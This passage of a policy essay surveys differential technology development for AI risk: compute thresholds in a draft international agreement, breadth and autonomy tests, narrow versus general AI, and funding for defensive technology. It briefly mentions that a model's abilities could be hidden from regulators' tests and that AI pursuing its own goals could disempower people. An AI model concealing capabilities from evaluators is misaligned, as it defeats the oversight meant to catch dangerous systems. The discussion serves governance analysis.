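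In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turn Bostrom's principle into a method for choosing what to fund, delay or regulate. They distinguish technologies that increase a risk from three kinds that reduce it.

| Kind of technology | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm or makes a catastrophe possible | Research that makes a virus spread more easily |
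| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Electronic locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm without changing the risky technology | Air filters |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

In these terms, people who think narrow AI is enough are proposing it as a substitute for superintelligence. Alignment research is a safety technology, and most of the tools against asteroids, pathogens and software flaws are defensive.

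Sandberg thinks the approach works best when a protective technology acts directly on the problem and people can easily judge its effects. He expects it to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. This favours funding a pathogen detector over funding a more capable general model in the hope that someone will use it for defence. He also warns against adding safety late. The US military, for example, resented the locks on its nuclear weapons and may have deliberately set some of the codes to all zeros.

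### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar idea popular in the technology industry. In *d/acc* (2025), he says he is enthusiastic about technology in general but worried that superintelligent AI could kill people or permanently disempower them. He wants to accelerate technology while favouring inventions that help people defend themselves over those that help them cause harm. The "d" stands for decentralised and democratic as well as defensive and differential, so he would probably prefer air filters that anyone can buy to Bostrom's system of universal surveillance. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) lists biological defence, computer security, public reasoning and physical resilience among the fields it covers.

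Buterin's optimistic version of differential development combines acceleration with a way to slow AI down. According to Coinlive, he proposes legal liability for people who build, deploy or use AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" that would work through industrial-scale hardware.

### Forethought's list and Aguirre's limits

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, made a list of protective applications in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They divide them into three groups:

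- **Tools for judgement**, such as better forecasting.
- **Tools for coordination**, such as automated negotiation that could help AI companies find an alternative to racing.
- **Tools for particular risks**, such as automated alignment research.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that developers can bring these tools forward by collecting suitable training data, adapting existing models, reserving computing power, and removing obstacles unrelated to AI. Gaining a few months could be enough to have a defence ready in time. If attackers will be able to use a new capability in 12 months and the defence against it will take 15, speeding up the defence by four months means it is ready first. However, many of these tools would be built on general-purpose models, so the list supports choosing applications carefully more than keeping AI narrow.

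Aguirre would combine such choices with legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, with security features in the chips to help enforce them. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. More limited systems would get a safe harbour from this liability, which would give companies a financial reason to build tools. Regulators would demand the strongest safety guarantees for the most dangerous systems.

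He thinks a guarantee should state the probability of failure and give a reason to believe that number. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, he calls for an "Apollo project" to develop methods for proving that a system has a property such as a working off-switch. The project would also rewrite existing software in provably secure form, build controls into AI chips, and pay for scientific research that uses AI. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but nobody can yet do this for a large neural network.

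### Would limits block protection against other hazards?

Critics of such limits say these would take away tools people need against pandemics, asteroids and other dangers. Sandberg reports a strong version of this argument, in which a safe superintelligence could solve almost any other global problem, so people should develop it before other dangerous technologies arrive. Whether a particular limit would block useful tools depends on what it prohibits.

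The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It also says that innovative AI tools may bring great benefits to health and prosperity. It defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so it would not prohibit an asteroid tracker, a protein model or a present-day chatbot. But it gives no thresholds or means of enforcement, so it is unclear how much other research a government would restrict to make the prohibition work.

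The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is much more specific. It would treat new training runs according to the number of operations they use:

- Below 10²², developers could train models without approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need approval from inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal unless the coalition's technical body granted an exemption.

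According to the text, research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling, is "permitted and encouraged" if it does not advance general abilities. The technical body could exempt activities such as medical technology, even above the upper limit. Developers could keep running existing general models and adapt them with up to 10²³ further operations. SecureBio, for example, could continue using language models to sort suspicious genetic sequences found in sewage.

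The objection is therefore wrong about most narrow tools, but the draft would still hinder them. It restricts research on faster and more efficient AI chips, which weather and protein models also use. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each training run in the middle range, and either side could refuse. In an outbreak, an unrelated dispute between the two governments might delay a model for designing vaccines. The draft allows some kinds of training to be presumed acceptable, so an exemption agreed in advance would reduce that risk.

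The agreement would also prevent better general models, including some that might find software flaws or help design drugs. Scher and colleagues admit that it gives up beneficial capabilities, and Aguirre calls slower cures "a real cost". Both would allow restrictions to end once people know how to build more powerful systems safely. Aguirre argues that waiting keeps most of the eventual benefits, while a mistake could end everything. This is persuasive for benefits that can wait, but some people would die before the delayed cures arrived.

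### Measuring training compute

Scher and colleagues would rather limit AI by what it can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They use the number of training operations instead, because inspectors can measure it.

The table compares several models with the draft's limits. The research group Epoch AI estimated the figures for AlphaFold 2 and Grok 4, and ESM3's developers reported its figure. The figure for METAGENE-1, the wastewater model, is based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per unit of training data. It assumes about four genetic letters per unit.

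| Model | Kind of system | Training operations | A new run of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicts protein shapes | About 3 × 10²¹ | Allowed |
| METAGENE-1 | Analyses genetic material | About 2 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| ESM3, largest version | Designs proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Needs an exemption |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General language model | About 3 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Grok 4 | General language model | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Prohibited |

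A limit on computing power could easily prohibit a language model like Grok 4 while allowing the protein model AlphaFold 2, which used less than a hundred-thousandth as much. But the language model DeepSeek-V3 used only three times as much computing power as the protein model ESM3, so a limit set comfortably below DeepSeek-V3 would also prohibit the largest protein models.

Better algorithms make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, they would have fallen by a factor of 3⁵ = 243, so a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have required 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start. To keep the same limit on ability, governments would have to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10²¹, barely more than was used to train AlphaFold 2.

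### Testing breadth and autonomy

Regulators could instead test how many kinds of tasks a model can do. That would let them exempt ESM3, which cannot plan a business or write a persuasive letter. But they could run the test only after training, when a dangerous general model might already exist. Developers could also hide a model's abilities or add new ones after the test. A model that passed because it knew only biology might still help someone make a weapon, and several narrow models might be general when combined.

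Inspectors could get some evidence of breadth beforehand from the training data. The draft agreement already requires developers to show them all the data and code for monitored runs. A model trained only on protein sequences has no obvious way to learn diplomacy. This check would be less useful for a model that finds software flaws, because code and technical manuals contain a lot of ordinary language and reasoning.

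Autonomy is even harder to regulate through the model, because it depends largely on how people use the model. As the Scientist AI proposal showed, a short program can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent. A limit on autonomy would also apply to harmless devices, such as the DART spacecraft, unless it also depended on what the system could do.

The tests seem more useful together. Regulators could use computing power to decide which training runs to inspect, data and breadth to decide which to exempt, and autonomy to set rules for use. They would still have to judge hard cases, and companies would have a strong reason to describe general systems as narrow.

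### Narrow tools that help attackers

Choosing protective technologies requires knowing which ones are protective, and inventors have often been wrong. Sandberg recalls that when someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber.

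A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* summarises a related argument against steering technology, which adds that dangerous technologies can also protect people and that the people steering it have other motives. The commenter does not think this justifies giving up on steering. Funders can start with the cases that are fairly clear. For example, an air filter is much harder to misuse than a program that designs proteins.

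Developers can restrict access to tools that are useful for both defense and attack, and warn defenders first, as the researchers who tested DNA screening did. Aguirre would also ban the open release of some powerful tools, because anyone who can modify a model can probably remove its safeguards. These measures make misuse harder but cannot prevent it. Narrow AI therefore reduces the danger from AI systems that pursue their own goals much more than it reduces the danger from people who intend harm.

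### When general and narrow research feed each other

Narrow and general AI are also difficult to develop separately because they share methods. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a type of neural network, in 2017 to translate languages. It became the basis of large language models, and ESM3 and METAGENE-1 also use it. Self-play and reinforcement learning improved programs for particular games before developers applied similar methods to general models.

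Halting research on general methods would slow some narrow research, but unrestricted narrow research might produce a method that makes general AI cheaper to build. Scher and colleagues accept that their restrictions would have to cover a fairly broad range of AI research. The best reply to this concern is that developers can still make progress with existing methods. They can collect better data, build specialised models and connect them to laboratories or telescopes without inventing a new way to train general systems.

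### Does faster science favour defence?

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) presents a model in which faster science helps defenders. Large organisations use the newest technology for defence, while small groups that want to cause harm use technology that is *T* years old. If technology improves by a fraction *g* each year, the defenders' advantage is proportional to (1 + *g*)^*T*. With a lag of 20 years, this factor is 1.8 at 3% annual improvement and 2.7 at 5%.

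In the same model, AI could undermine this advantage. If AI gave small groups access to half of the technology they would otherwise lack, the advantage would fall to 1.3 at 3% growth and 1.5 at 5%. In that case, the advantage could never exceed 2, however fast science advanced. In this example, keeping dangerous capabilities away from small groups helps more than speeding up science from 3% to 5%. The model assumes that large organisations are the defenders, so it leaves out hostile governments.

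Faster science may also not help if a weapon arrives before the defence or is much easier to make than to stop. Differential development can delay the weapon as well as fund the defence, but that requires cooperation, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns may be difficult to get. The paper also argues that delaying AI for a year could be worthwhile even if nobody can delay other dangerous technologies, but that delaying it for centuries probably would not be.

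Sandberg's review of past bans suggests that bans tend to succeed in delaying a technology when it needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide. Advanced AI currently meets only the first of these conditions.

### Who pays for prevention

Funding a defence requires much less agreement than banning something dangerous, because one willing funder may be enough. Suppose ten funders independently consider a useful project and each has a 20% chance of supporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The same calculation applies to ten developers who each have a 20% chance of building something dangerous.

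Private companies have little reason to fund prevention, since they cannot charge most of the people they protect. Public bodies, charities and a few investors put money into it in 2025 and 2026:

| Funder | Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and partners | July 2025 | £15 million | Research on alignment |
| DARPA | August 2025 | $8.5 million | Prizes for the top three teams in its cyber defence final |
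| OpenAI and other investors | October 2025 | $30 million | Valthos, a company developing AI for biological defence |
| OpenAI Foundation | October 2025 | $25 billion promised | Curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations | Finding and fixing software flaws |

These sums are not directly comparable. Credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, and the OpenAI Foundation set no deadline for its $25 billion and did not say how much would go to resilience. Two of the largest commitments come from organisations tied to companies that are developing more capable general AI, so they are not evidence that protection is improving faster than the danger is growing.

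Some defences, such as software security, can attract private investment because they have paying customers. 80,000 Hours describes a programme by the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First for founders who want to build defensive technology. Other defences may need governments to buy them first. Solar panels were once too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, but Sandberg notes that their price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total sold. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by almost 90%. Early government orders for air filters or pathogen sequencing might lower their prices in a similar way, though neither is certain to get cheaper as quickly.
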